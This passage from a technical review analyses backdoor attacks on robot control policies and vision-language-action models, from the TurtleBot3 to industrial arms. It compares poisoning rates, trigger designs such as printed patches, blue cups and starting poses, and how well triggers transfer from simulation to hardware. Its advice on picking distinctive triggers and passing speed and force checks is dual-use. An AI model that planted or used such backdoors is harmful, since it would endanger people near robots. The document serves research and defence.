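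A simpler explanation is that the older attacks never worked on this task, even in simulation. The first version of the paper gives no simulated success rates for them. All three have done well in video games with a handful of possible actions, but the TurtleBot3 takes continuous speed commands. Rathbun and colleagues adapted two of the attacks to continuous commands and tested them on three simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a running cheetah. SleeperNets succeeded in 0% to 7.5% of triggered steps and TrojDRL in 20% to 66%. However, SleeperNets reached 99.8% at the simulated junction, so failure isn't inevitable.

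DGBA may also have had an advantage in training. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only alter a small share of the data, but their method adds a training objective that pushes the policy directly towards the target command. TrojDRL does this only indirectly, through rewards. The direct objective could produce a stronger backdoor whether or not the policy runs on a physical robot.

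A team with the trained policies could separate these causes without many new robot trials. During each hardware run, they would record the camera images, the laser readings, the network's command and the command the motors received. They could then change one element at a time. The table shows the results to expect for an older attack if each cause acted alone.

| Test | Backdoor never learned | Navigation software | Laser readings | Look of the printed patch |
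|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch in the simulator | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| The same, with the navigation software added | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Network's own command on the robot | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recorded images with laser readings from training | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Patch pasted into recorded images, with the recorded laser readings | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |

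In the fourth test, laser readings that contradict the image could confuse the network by themselves, so the team would have to choose readings from training steps at a similar distance from an obstacle. If several causes contribute, more than one change will restore part of the success rate, and the size of each improvement will indicate how much the corresponding cause matters.

DGBA's result suggests that robot owners can't rely on the navigation software's standard settings to block attacks. If the software did block most attacks, stricter speed limits and braking would be an easy defence.

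### Which came first

Rathbun and colleagues describe their hardware runs as the first example of a reinforcement-learning backdoor transferring to a real robot, and the dates support this claim. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference with a September 2025 submission deadline. Huang and colleagues' paper, which doesn't mention Daze, was probably finished later, since its first version cites the proceedings of a robotics conference held in late October 2025.

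The claim holds only if it is limited to reinforcement learning. Backdoored lane detectors had already steered real vehicles, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes another physical attack, TrojanRobot, which inserts a tampered vision-language model into a robot's perception software. Neither kind of system learned its backdoor by trial and error in a simulator. The survey lists the physics simulator MuJoCo as the only test environment for Baffle, a 2024 attack on policies that learn from recorded data by reinforcement learning.

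Which group came first is less clear when the work is judged by kind of evidence. Rathbun and colleagues were probably the first to show that a backdoor can transfer from a simulator to a physical robot. Huang and colleagues were the first to publish success rates and to compare several attacks on the same robot, but their figures are hard to check because they did not report the number of trials.

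### Legged robots and drones

Published work does not appear to include a hardware test of a backdoored policy on a legged robot or a drone. The closest case is *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026), which attacks a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The trigger is a patch of small stones or low spikes on the floor, which produces an unusual pattern of forces in the robot's legs when it walks across. A vision-language model that plans the robot's route receives a summary of those forces, and the backdoored version then sends the robot towards a blue cylinder that represents a person.

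The planner learned this from labelled examples rather than from rewards. Ordinary walking also produces sudden forces, such as when the robot starts, stops or brushes against a wall, so the team included many such events with normal behaviour as the correct response. On recorded inputs, the planner chose the cylinder in 61 of 80 cases with the stone patch, 6 of 80 with other bumps and 1 of 80 with normal walking. Zhang and colleagues describe the test cases as held out from training. But all 124 stone-patch examples in their dataset went into training, so the 80 stone-patch test cases must either come from other recordings or overlap with the training data.

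They expect the attack to work more often over a whole crossing, because the planner gets several chances to respond. If three inputs in a row were independent, the chance of at least one response would rise from 76% to about 99%. The chance of a false alarm during a series of ordinary bumps would also rise, from 7.5% to about 21%.

The closed-loop runs in Gazebo were only demonstrations, partly because the robot's route didn't always cross the stones. Zhang and colleagues plan to test a real Go1 next. The transfer could be harder than with a printed patch or a foam cross, because the trigger depends on how feet, stones and joints interact, and simulators tend to reproduce such forces less accurately than shapes. Even in simulation, stones that were too sparse produced an unreliable force pattern, and stones that were too dense or too tall could make the robot fall before the planner redirected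 it.

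## Does domain randomization weaken or preserve a trigger?

Domain randomization is one of the most common ways to prepare a simulator-trained policy for hardware, and it could plausibly either weaken a backdoor or help it. A policy trained in thousands of random scenes might learn to ignore a trigger such as a printed square. But the variety that makes the intended task work on a real robot might also make the planted behaviour work there.

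### Training over many simulators

A simulator has adjustable parameters, ξ, such as the colour of the floor, the height of a table or the friction of the wheels. Domain randomization draws ξ from a distribution p(ξ) instead of fixing it, and training looks for the policy π with the lowest average loss:

E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of [ E over z ~ p(z | ξ) of ℓ(π(z), a) ]

Here z is the observation, a is the correct action and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from a. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation. The aim is for the randomized simulator to be able to produce every observation that the real world can, even if only rarely. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) states the same condition as a non-zero probability of drawing the real world's parameters. For continuous parameters,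 it requires a non-zero probability of drawing values from a region around the real ones where a policy's performance hardly changes.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out how well this can succeed. They model the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, one of which is the real one, and assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over the set. In a task of H steps, that policy falls short of the best policy for the real world by at most the order of

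D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D limits how many steps it takes to get from any state to any other. The worst possible shortfall grows in proportion to H, so the loss per step shrinks as tasks get longer. The proof needs a policy with memory, which can work out from its first steps which world it is in, for example by noticing that the wheels slip. The TurtleBot3 policy uses only its current readings, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

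With infinitely many worlds, the bound becomes C/ν + Lε. C is a well-designed reference policy's largest loss in any world, ν is the probability of drawing a world within a distance ε of the real one, and L measures how quickly performance changes with that distance. The bound gets worse as ν shrinks because a policy with a high average can still do badly in rare worlds. Doubling the range of five independent parameters can cut ν by a factor of 32. This is only an upper bound, so performance needn't fall that much, but wider ranges are not automatically better. One remedy is to widen the ranges gradually as the policy improves. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to manipulate a physical Rubik's Cube.

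### Which variations help the proper task

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of variation in more than 10,000 real trials. They trained a vision-language-action model on five two-armed tasks, such as stacking bowls, with 100 simulated demonstrations per task and setting. The averages below weight the five tasks equally.

| What varied in the simulator | Average success rate on the real robot |
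|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Changes in geometry helped more than changes in appearance. Varying the scene at every simulation step instead of once per episode also helped, raising the average to 26.7% for camera position and 21.0% for backgrounds, but only to 13.7% for lighting.

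The ranking doesn't hold for every robot. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid walked successfully in 41% of tests without visual randomization, 48% with varied camera positions and 87% with varied lighting. In *ARSTAG* (2026), a simulated arm trained without varied backgrounds never grasped a screw when the background changed, while one trained with them succeeded in 77.5% of tests. The most useful variation seems to depend on the task and on what will differ at deployment.

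None of these policies had a backdoor, but the results are still relevant to triggers because camera position and table height also change where an object appears in the image and how large it looks.

### Varying the scene and varying the trigger

Domain randomization varies the scene around the trigger, while trigger variation changes the trigger's colour, size or position during poisoning. The owner usually controls the scene and the attacker controls the trigger, but an attacker who supplies the simulator controls both.

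Whether domain randomization affects a trigger depends on how the trigger is added to the simulated image. A pasted patch keeps its brightness and position, but if the trigger is an object in the simulated room, changes in lighting and camera position affect it like everything else. In the second case, an owner who randomizes the camera position may be training the backdoor to work from more angles.

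Data augmentation of photographs has a similar effect, because it transforms the trigger along with the rest of a poisoned picture. Whether this weakens the attack depends on the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), augmentation made a trigger in one corner of the image almost useless but strengthened an attack that put the pattern in all four corners. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reports that rotating, cropping and mirroring raised one attack's success rate from 41% to 63%. That attack's trigger covered the whole image, so a crop or rotation could not remove it.

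The strength of the augmentation also matters. In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024), the attack's success rate over images rose by 3.5 points with weak augmentation, then fell quickly as augmentation got stronger. All three studies used image classifiers and transformations that changed the trigger itself, so they provide little evidence about randomizing only the scene.

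### Would a policy learn to ignore the trigger?

People who expect domain randomization to weaken backdoors can argue that it teaches a policy to ignore appearance. That is true of the floor's colour if the colour has nothing to do with the correct action. In symbols,

E[a | task state, floor colour] = E[a | task state].

When domain randomization varies a colour independently of the correct action, reacting to that colour doesn't help the policy and can cause errors, so training removes the reaction. A trigger differs because the attacker has made it predict the action, so a policy that ignored it would get every poisoned step wrong. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) similarly describes a trigger as an "easy to learn but bad" feature that correlates strongly with the target label.

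Scene randomization could even strengthen the association. If every poisoned step shows the patch on the same grey floor, the network may learn to respond to the patch and the floor together, whereas varying the floor leaves the patch as the only thing the poisoned steps reliably share. A behaviour learned against one background can fail badly against another, as it did for the screw-grasping arm in *ARSTAG*, and a planted behaviour could fail in the same way.

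This reply applies to the best possible policy, but with finite training, a rare cue may be harder to learn when everything else in the image keeps changing. Two theoretical papers, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) and *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), find that, for classifiers, a trigger of a given strength works best along directions in which the clean data vary least. This suggests that random textures would weaken a coloured patch, because they make the clean images vary more in colour. Random textures don't change an ideal depth image, so they wouldn't hide Rathbun and colleagues' foam cross, although randomly placed objects might. The argument that randomization weakens a trigger is therefore much stronger when the owner happens to randomize the feature the trigger relies on.

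### When random scenery looks like the trigger

Domain randomization might also weaken a trigger, because random textures or objects will sometimes resemble it in steps where the policy still learns the correct action. How much this matters depends on how often it happens.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a share b of training steps contains the trigger with the attacker's target action. A share q contains a harmless look-alike with the correct action, which is different. If the policy can't tell the two patterns apart, the best estimate of the probability of the target action, given the pattern, is

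b / (b + q).

Let b be 1%, the target action a full left turn, and the correct action driving straight.

| Look-alikes, q | Probability of the target action | Policy that picks the likeliest action | Policy that outputs the average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | Turns fully | 91% of a full turn |
| 1% | 50% | Could do either | 50% of a full turn |
| 5% | 17% | Drives straight | 17% of a full turn |

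Domain randomization can produce clean training steps that resemble the trigger. A few of them have little effect on the backdoor. Once they outnumber the poisoned steps, a policy that picks the most likely action stops responding to the trigger, while one that outputs an average action still responds, but more weakly.

The resulting policy depends on the training loss. Minimizing the squared error produces the mean of the possible actions. Minimizing the absolute error, as Jin and colleagues do, produces the median, which is the more common action when there are only two. A weakened response can be useless to an attacker. Huang and colleagues' TurtleBot3 turns left on a radius of about 7 centimetres at the speeds they chose. Averaging that command with five times as many steps of driving straight at full speed widens the radius to nearly 70 centimetres.

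Reinforcement learning also accounts for how much reward a mistake loses, so a policy is more likely to unlearn a dangerous target action by accident than a harmless one. In the earlier invented example of Daze, taking the target action at the trigger was worth 60 points. In the real reward for the junction task, reaching the goal earns 200 points and a collision subtracts 100, so crashing because of a look-alike loses about 300 points. When the other robot is in the way, accelerating at the pattern is better than braking only if 60b is greater than 300q. With b at 1%, look-alikes in just over 0.2% of steps would make braking the better choice.

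A simple trigger could plausibly have that many look-alikes. Suppose the simulator paints surfaces in random colours and the network accepts any colour that differs from the trigger's by up to 10% of the full range on each of the three colour channels. About 0.8% of surfaces would then match a trigger of one medium colour. For a pattern of four squares in different colours, the chance that four random surfaces match in the right order is about 4 in a billion. An attacker can avoid most accidental look-alikes by choosing a distinctive pattern.

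However, the network may respond to a broader category than the attacker intended. *FlipVLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model with a backdoor triggered by a red mug. With orange mugs, the model completed its proper task in only 65% to 83% of cases, possibly because orange resembles red. In *BEAT* (2025), a backdoor triggered by a vase also activated when only part of a vase was visible and when a scene contained several different-looking vases. This breadth makes it easier for a real object to set off a backdoor learned from images, but it also increases the number of harmless objects that could set it off.

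The closest thing to a test of this argument comes from image classifiers. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) tested CutMix, which cuts a rectangle out of one training picture, pastes it into another and mixes their labels. CutMix reduced the share of images on which a patch trigger worked from 100% to 36%, probably because some rectangles carried the patch into pictures of other classes and so weakened its link with the target label. Mixup, which blends whole pictures together, did not stop the attack. But CutMix copies the actual trigger, whereas random scenery would resemble it only by chance.

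### Varied patches on the TurtleBot3

Only Huang and colleagues have measured trigger variation in a control policy on hardware. They removed or changed one part of DGBA at a time. The rates are shares of whole trials on the robot, and the training algorithm was PPO.

| Version of the attack | Target behaviour with the patch | Goal reached without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGBA, 5% of steps poisoned | 83.5% | 89.1% |
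| No physical-style augmentation | 56.7% | 88.5% |
| One fixed patch | 43.4% | 86.0% |
| Poisoned steps chosen at random | 51.6% | 90.2% |
| 10% of steps poisoned | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| 15% of steps poisoned | 89.4% | 81.6% |

Physical-style augmentation edits each patch to imitate the effects of a camera. According to the appendix, brightness and contrast vary between 0.7 and 1.3 times the original, and a random rectangle covers part of the patch in a quarter of cases. The scaling step resizes the patch by a factor of 0.6 to 2.2, then returns it to its original 16 pixels. This can blur the patch but doesn't change how far away it looks. If the appendix is accurate, the 27 points that augmentation added can't come from training at different distances. The main text also lists perspective warping, which the appendix leaves out.

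Fainter versions of the patch may have helped for a reason that *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* explains for simple classifiers such as logistic regression. If the trigger's strength at test time is fixed, strengthening the training trigger helps the attack up to a point and then hurts it, because the model separates very vivid poisoned examples so easily that it stops learning from them. A policy trained only on a vivid digital patch might therefore respond weakly to a duller paper one.

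Huang and colleagues gave the three older attacks the same augmentation, but with PPO they still succeeded in only 21.3% to 57.0% of trials. DGBA's success rate with one fixed patch falls within that range, even though it still trains the policy directly towards the target command. Direct training therefore probably doesn't explain all of DGBA's lead, although the missing trial counts make any comparison uncertain.

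The 40-point difference between one fixed patch and many may not come from variety alone, because the patch generator may also optimise the patches. The main text describes a network trained only to reconstruct patches from noise, but the appendix adds a training term that favours patches that push the policy's command towards the target, which resembles the search for an adversarial patch. Replacing the generator with a fixed patch removes both the variety and the optimisation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing one optimised patch and, separately, many unoptimised ones would distinguish them.

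Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the benefit of variety. They state that the attack's loss varies less across laser readings with a random choice of patches than with a fixed one:

Var[L with varied patches] ≤ Var[L with a fixed patch].

They don't prove this, and it isn't true in general. One counterexample has two equally likely laser states, A and B, and a policy with the following losses.

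| Patch | Loss in state A | Loss in state B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Either one, with equal chance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |

An attacker who always uses patch 1 has zero variance across states, and adding patch 2 creates some. Mixing patches can therefore raise the variance above that of the steadiest patch, but never above the average of the patches' separate variances, which is 0.125 here. Low variance also doesn't imply success, since a patch that fails equally in every state has zero variance.

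A simpler explanation is that varied triggers cover more of the ways a printed patch can look on camera. The attacker can't predict that look exactly, but a policy trained on many variants is more likely to have seen something close to it. The tests of object detectors with varied triggers are consistent with this. The drawback is that many of the poisoned steps may show variants unlike the real object. If an attacker poisons 1% of steps and only a tenth of the variants resemble the real object, just 0.1% of steps directly train the policy to respond to it. The other variants help only as far as the network generalises from them.

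Rathbun and colleagues say that slightly varying their simulated cross made the target action harder to learn. They did not try a policy trained with a fixed cross on the robots, so nobody knows whether the variation was necessary. They also point out that randomization can make poisoning harder to notice, because odd-looking training data are normal in a randomized simulator.

### The missing experiment

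No published experiment appears to vary the strength of domain randomization and measure how often a physical trigger then works. Huang and colleagues only switched augmentation of the patch on or off.

Leibovich and colleagues' study of ordinary grasping shows that such an experiment is feasible. They trained 60 policies, three for each of 20 randomization settings that ranged from none to heavy. Each policy then made 49 attempts to lift a cube with a real arm, one from each starting position in a seven-by-seven grid. Success rates ranged from 0% to 92%. When the team repeated the whole evaluation, the two rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.97, so 49 attempts were enough to rank policies that differ this much.

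A backdoor version of the experiment could use three levels of scene randomization, each with and without objects that look like the trigger in the scene. For each of these six combinations, researchers would train a clean policy, a policy poisoned with a fixed trigger and a policy poisoned with a varied trigger. Three training runs of each would produce 54 policies. Testing every policy 49 times with the real trigger object and 49 times without it would take about 110 to 135 hours at Leibovich and colleagues' pace, close to the 130 hours they spent.

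The team would also test the trigger in the simulator, to distinguish a backdoor that the policy never learned from one that failed to transfer to the real arm. If randomization teaches policies to ignore the trigger, the simulated success rate should fall as randomization gets stronger, even without look-alikes of the trigger. If the look-alikes weaken the backdoor, the simulated rate should fall only when they are present, and most sharply once they are about as common as the poisoned steps. If randomization preserves triggers, the success rate on the real arm should move closer to the simulated rate as the scenes become more varied.

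The target behaviour should be something that even a clumsy policy can do, such as swinging the arm to one side. Otherwise, policies trained without randomization might fail at the attacker's task only because they are bad at controlling a real arm.

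## Robot arms trained with the real trigger object

People often train robot arms on demonstrations recorded on the arm itself, without a simulator. An attacker who contributes some of these recordings can put the trigger object on the table during filming. The policy then learns from camera images of the real object, like those it will receive in use, rather than from images edited to add a trigger.

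Training with the real trigger object removes most of the reality gap. The same lens, exposure control and resizing software process the trigger's image in training and in use, so the backdoor doesn't have to transfer from a digitally inserted trigger to a physical one. The commands are also recorded on a real arm, with friction in its joints.

### What still varies between trials

The object's position changes from trial to trial, but its size in the image changes little if the camera is fixed above or beside the table. If the software shrinks the earlier pinhole camera's 640-pixel-wide frame to 224 pixels, a cup 8 centimetres wide and 80 centimetres away is about 19 pixels wide in the policy's input. Moving the cup 10 centimetres nearer or farther changes its width to 22 or 17 pixels. Moving it 10 centimetres sideways shifts it by 24 pixels, more than its own width. A patch's size in the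 image changes much more when a wheeled robot approaches it from across a room.

The arm can also block the camera's view of the trigger. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues warn that this would often happen if the trigger were on a workpiece or the arm itself, and could make the attack less reliable. If the planted behaviour is to pick up the trigger object, the gripper covers part of the object just when the arm needs to hold it properly.

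Demonstrations recorded in one afternoon show the scene only in that afternoon's light. Huang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test unfamiliar surroundings or arrangements of objects, and none of the other hardware studies of arms discussed below reports success rates under different lighting. Finally, an arm can respond to the trigger as intended but then fail to grasp the object. Even with an unpoisoned policy, Huang and colleagues' arm completed its hardest task in only 7 of 20 trials.

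### Five altered episodes on two industrial arms

Zhang and colleagues used two industrial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. They poisoned five episodes, 10% of the total, and in each one changed only one segment of the arm's movement while the trigger object was in view. Besides the screw-sorting task, both arms had a boxing task, clearing items from a table onto a tray.

| Task and arm | Task completed without the trigger | Attack succeeded with the trigger |
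|---|---|---|
| Sorting, FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Sorting, xArm 6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Boxing, FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Boxing, xArm 6 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The paper is slightly unclear about what counted as a successful attack. In the text, the arm chooses a wrong target or puts an object in the wrong place, but in the picture captions, it drops a screw or a coil of solder wire while lifting it. If the captions are right, the planted behaviour is a single gripper command, which is about the easiest one an attacker could choose.

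Industrial controllers can clip or reject commands that exceed limits on speed, torque or force. Opening the gripper too early exceeds none of these limits, so the checks do not stop the attack. Placing the triggers near the edge of an overhead camera's view, away from the parts the arm was handling, also helped the attack.

### Disruption and control on a real arm

Huang and colleagues set a harder goal for their attack. The trigger was an extra blue cup, which the robot had to place stably on a white plate without grasping any of the objects in the original task. The instruction stayed the same. Their arm, an AgileX PiPER, ran one policy for four tasks, adapted from the vision-language-action model π0.5. For each task, they recorded 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones.

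The table shows outcome counts from 20 trials per task and condition. The last three columns are for the poisoned policy with the blue cup present.

| Proper task | Unpoisoned policy, no blue cup: proper task done | Poisoned policy, no blue cup: proper task done | Attacker's task done | Proper task done | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bowl onto white plate | 15 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Toy apple into blue bowl | 14 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
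| Yellow cup into blue tray | 14 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Toy apple into blue bowl, then to blue tray | 7 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| All four | 50 | 48 | 46 | 8 | 26 |

The arm failed its own task in 72 of the 80 triggered trials. In 46 of those, it completed the attacker's task (57.5% of all 80, with an interval of about 47% to 68%). In the other 26, the attacker disrupted the robot without controlling it. The arm never put the apple in the bowl in the first apple task when the blue cup was present, but it completed the attacker's task of putting the cup on the plate in only 8 of 20 trials.

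The lack of a test of an unpoisoned policy with the blue cup on the table matters much less for the 46 completed attacks than for the 72 failures, because an unpoisoned arm is unlikely to put a particular cup on a particular plate by accident. The first task is an exception, because an unpoisoned arm that mistook the blue cup for the blue bowl would put it on the white plate, as the attacker wants. Leaving out that task barely changes the success rate, with 34 successes in the remaining 60 trials.

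Two poisoned demonstrations per task may be enough because the 800 clean demonstrations already cover grasping, lifting and placing, including with a cup that differs from the trigger mainly in colour. The policy then only has to learn which object to pick up and where to put it.

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who both contributes recordings and trains the policy, using a method that keeps the many clean examples from outweighing the few poisoned ones. In simulation, replacing this method with ordinary mixed training lowered the target success rate from 86.4% to 68.8% with the same trigger. An attacker who could only add two demonstrations to a dataset would probably succeed fewer than 46 times in 80.

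### Why weaker attacks fail late

Attacks on robot arms differ in their intended outcomes. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, compares three of them on a simulated task in which the arm should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm moves away from the groceries. Under DropVLA, it approaches one of them but opens its gripper at the wrong moment. Under GoBA, it instead picks up a box with a toxic-substance label and carries it away.

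The simulated comparison by Huang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how late attempts at control can break down. They counted five stages in order:

1. The gripper comes within 8 centimetres of the trigger object.
2. Both fingers touch it.
3. The object rises by at least 5 centimetres.
4. The gripper lets go.
5. The object rests near the centre of the plate, almost motionless, for 12 consecutive steps.

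With the paper's version of GoBA, the share of episodes in which the arm released the object was 49.8 percentage points lower than the share in which it lifted the object. The attack still completed 7.6% of episodes, so the arm must have lifted the object in at least 57%. BackdoorVLA-VT reached the release stage in about 60% of episodes, but only a quarter of its releases left the object properly on the plate, compared with 96% of the new attack's releases.

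Huang and colleagues attribute the late failures to weak learning of the trigger and interference from clean examples. Errors carried over from earlier stages probably contribute too, since a small error in the grasp can spoil the placement. The last stage also has a strict criterion for success. An object that lands on the edge of the plate counts as a failure, though this might not matter to an attacker who wanted the arm to move a dangerous object.

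Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced GoBA in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. Despite the title, they tested it only in simulation. They sort triggered trials into three levels: the arm touches nothing, it tries the attacker's task and fails, or it completes it. Disruption and control respond differently to the amount of poisoned training data, as a comparison with Huang and colleagues' version of the same attack shows. The figures are averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

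| Model | Share of demonstrations poisoned | Failed the proper task | Completed the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 10% (Zhou and colleagues) | 98.9% | 58.4% |
| OpenVLA | 1% (Huang and colleagues) | 94.2% | 7.7% |
| π0 | 10% (Zhou and colleagues) | 100% | 97.0% |
| π0 | 1% (Huang and colleagues) | 73.3% | 13.3% |

With OpenVLA, cutting the poisoning rate tenfold barely reduced the trigger's ability to disrupt the robot's task, but it removed most of the attacker's control over what the robot did. Measuring only task failures would not have revealed this loss of control. The poisoning rate may not explain all of it, because the two teams also used different trigger objects and target tasks.

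The attack also succeeds less often when the trigger object is hard to grasp. Of the objects Zhou and colleagues used, people recording demonstrations found a knife the hardest to grasp. With the knife as the trigger, the OpenVLA arm completed the attacker's task in 25.6% of trials and tried but failed in 59.0%, so the knife usually activated the backdoor, but the arm couldn't handle it well. With a packet of cookies, the arm completed the task in 62.3% of trials and tried but failed in 32.5%.

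Zhou and colleagues conclude that the trigger's size has little effect, but their results support this only when a policy is tested with the size it was trained on. They trained a separate policy for each of four packet sizes, from a tenth of the normal width to one and a half times, and the attacker's task succeeded in 48% to 55% of trials at every size. When they tested a policy with a different size, the attack failed, except that the normal packet also worked on the policy trained with the largest one. According to their project page, adding a second packet far from the first lowered the completion rate by 7.3 points, and adding a third close to the first lowered it by up to 35.1 points. Several similar objects on a real workbench might therefore disrupt a backdoored arm.

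### Comparing the simulated and real arms

Huang and colleagues tested π0.5 both in simulation and on the real arm, which makes a comparison tempting.

| Setting | Target success rate | Clean success rate | Target rate divided by clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of four task sets | 80.3% | 93.2% | 0.86 |
| Real arm, all four tasks | 57.5% | 60.0% | 0.96 |

The ratios suggest but don't establish that the trigger worked as well in reality as in simulation, and that the real arm was worse at everything. Huang and colleagues trained the real policy on real recordings, so the table compares two separate backdoors, on different tasks, and doesn't measure how well one backdoor transfers from a simulator to a robot.

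Target success can also exceed clean success. In the longest real task, the arm completed its proper task in 6 of 20 trials without the blue cup and the attacker's task in 14 of 20 with it, a ratio of 2.3. For the first apple task, the ratio is 0.57. Where the ratio is 2.3, the proper task has two steps and the attacker's has one, so the ratio partly measures how hard the proper task is.

The trigger used on the real arm may differ from the one used in simulation. Huang and colleagues optimised the simulated trigger's texture, size and position to strengthen the attack, but they describe the real one only as a blue cup. With an unoptimised trigger, the simulated attack on another model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 20.4% of episodes, so a 57.5% success rate on the real arm would be surprisingly high if the cup was an ordinary one. Testing the real arm with both an optimised and an ordinary cup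 would show whether the optimisation matters outside the simulator.

### A blue cube and a typed word

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier hardware test of a backdoor meant to make a robot perform a whole task chosen by the attacker. Their attack, BackdoorVLA, poisoned 4% of the demonstrations for a Franka arm running the model π0-fast. They trained one policy to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin and another to put it on a plate. The target success rate averaged 50%, and the clean success rate was 60%.

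Li and colleagues report 200 trials but don't say how they divided them among attacks and conditions. The 95% confidence interval around BackdoorVLA's 50% is 43% to 57% if it had 200 triggered trials, and 35% to 65% if it had 40.

The result is limited evidence about physical triggers because the trigger combined a blue cube on the table with the word "magic" in the written instruction. The policy receives the word as text, not through a camera. In simulation, the same model completed the attacker's task in 55.0% of cases with the word alone, 41.5% with a trigger object alone and 48.2% with both. The real arm may therefore have responded mainly to the word, but Li and colleagues did not test the two parts separately on hardware. They also describe inserting the object into existing images, so it is unclear whether the real cube was on the table during recording.

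Another attack, TabVLA, succeeded in 20% of trials on the same arm with only the blue cube as its trigger, compared with 94% for the same model in simulation, where the visual trigger was a red dot. The 20% figure may understate the attack's effect because it counts only trials in which the arm stays still throughout, whereas the published photographs show the arm dropping the chicken partway through the movement.

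### Triggers in the background

An, Luo and colleagues (*FlowHijack*, 2026) used triggers that the arm doesn't have to touch, such as a white bag behind the table, a person in a plaid shirt or a cup with its lid on. They recorded ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks on a Franka arm. They report that the poisoned policies consistently failed when the trigger was present, but give no success rates or trial counts for the physical arm.

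In one reported case, the gripper stopped some distance from an ink bottle and missed it when the white bag was in view. In another, it closed on air just short of a bowl when the lid was on the cup. Both failures come from a small, constant error that the attack adds to the arm's intended movement. Causing a miss takes far less control than making the arm carry an object to a plate, and the result looks like an ordinary missed grasp. Without failure counts for the poisoned and unpoisoned policies, readers can't tell how often the bag or the lid caused a miss.

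The simulated tests are more informative about what the policy learned. With an upside-down cup as the trigger, the policy failed its task in more than 95% of trials when the cup was half to twice its original size, and in at least 95% at each of three positions. At one hundredth of the original size, the failure rate fell to 21%. An upright cup or one lying on its side caused failure in only about 10% of trials. The policy had therefore learned to respond to the cup's orientation rather than to cups in general, and the trigger still worked across the changes in position and size that are likely on a table. Zhou and colleagues found that their cookie packets tolerated much less change in size. However, An and colleagues counted any task failure as a successful attack, and they assumed that the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data.

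### The arm's starting pose

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the angles of an arm's six joints at the start of a task as the trigger. The policy receives these angles as numbers from sensors in the joints, so the trigger doesn't have to be visible to a camera, and lighting, viewpoint and occlusion don't affect the reading. An attacker needs some way to set the pose, and Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm could do it.

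Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the demonstrations and tested five policies on five tasks with an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm. The starting-pose trigger made the arm fail in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials. Two camera-based attacks did worse on the same arm, with 54.4% to 76.2% for BadVLA and 35.8% to 71.2% for TrojanRobot. The paper mentions 100 trials per task, which cannot produce a rate of 98.3%, so the published figures must involve some further averaging.

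TrojanRobot, from 2024, is the oldest of these attacks. The attacker adds the tampered vision module described earlier, rather than teaching the policy a new movement through poisoned demonstrations. In a robot with separate software for vision and movement, the arm can then move competently towards the wrong thing, so the attack depends mostly on whether the module recognises the trigger. Guo and colleagues ran their own tests of TrojanRobot on policies that turn images directly into movements, so their figures may not reflect how well it works on robots with separate vision software.

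Guo and colleagues attribute the gap between the attacks to changes in what the camera records. Comparing simulation with the real arm supports this. In simulation, all three attacks caused failure in 80% to 90% of trials on the three sets of shorter tasks, and only the camera-based ones did worse on the real arm. But the attacks also differ in what they make the arm do. The pose attack trains the arm to reverse each normal movement, whereas BadVLA, according to Zhou and colleagues, produces random actions. Guo and colleagues tried random movements with their own trigger on one model, SmolVLA. The table averages their results over the five real tasks.

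| Attack on SmolVLA | Failed without the trigger | Failed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pose, reversed movements | 11.2% | 90.8% |
| Starting pose, random movements | 24.5% | 71.0% |
| BadVLA | 15.0% | 64.9% |
| TrojanRobot | 13.8% | 49.4% |

When the planted movements were random, the starting-pose trigger raised the failure rate by about 46 points, slightly less than BadVLA's 50. Much of the pose attack's lead may therefore come from a planted movement that is easier to learn. Separating the two explanations would require training a camera trigger with reversed movements on the same arm.

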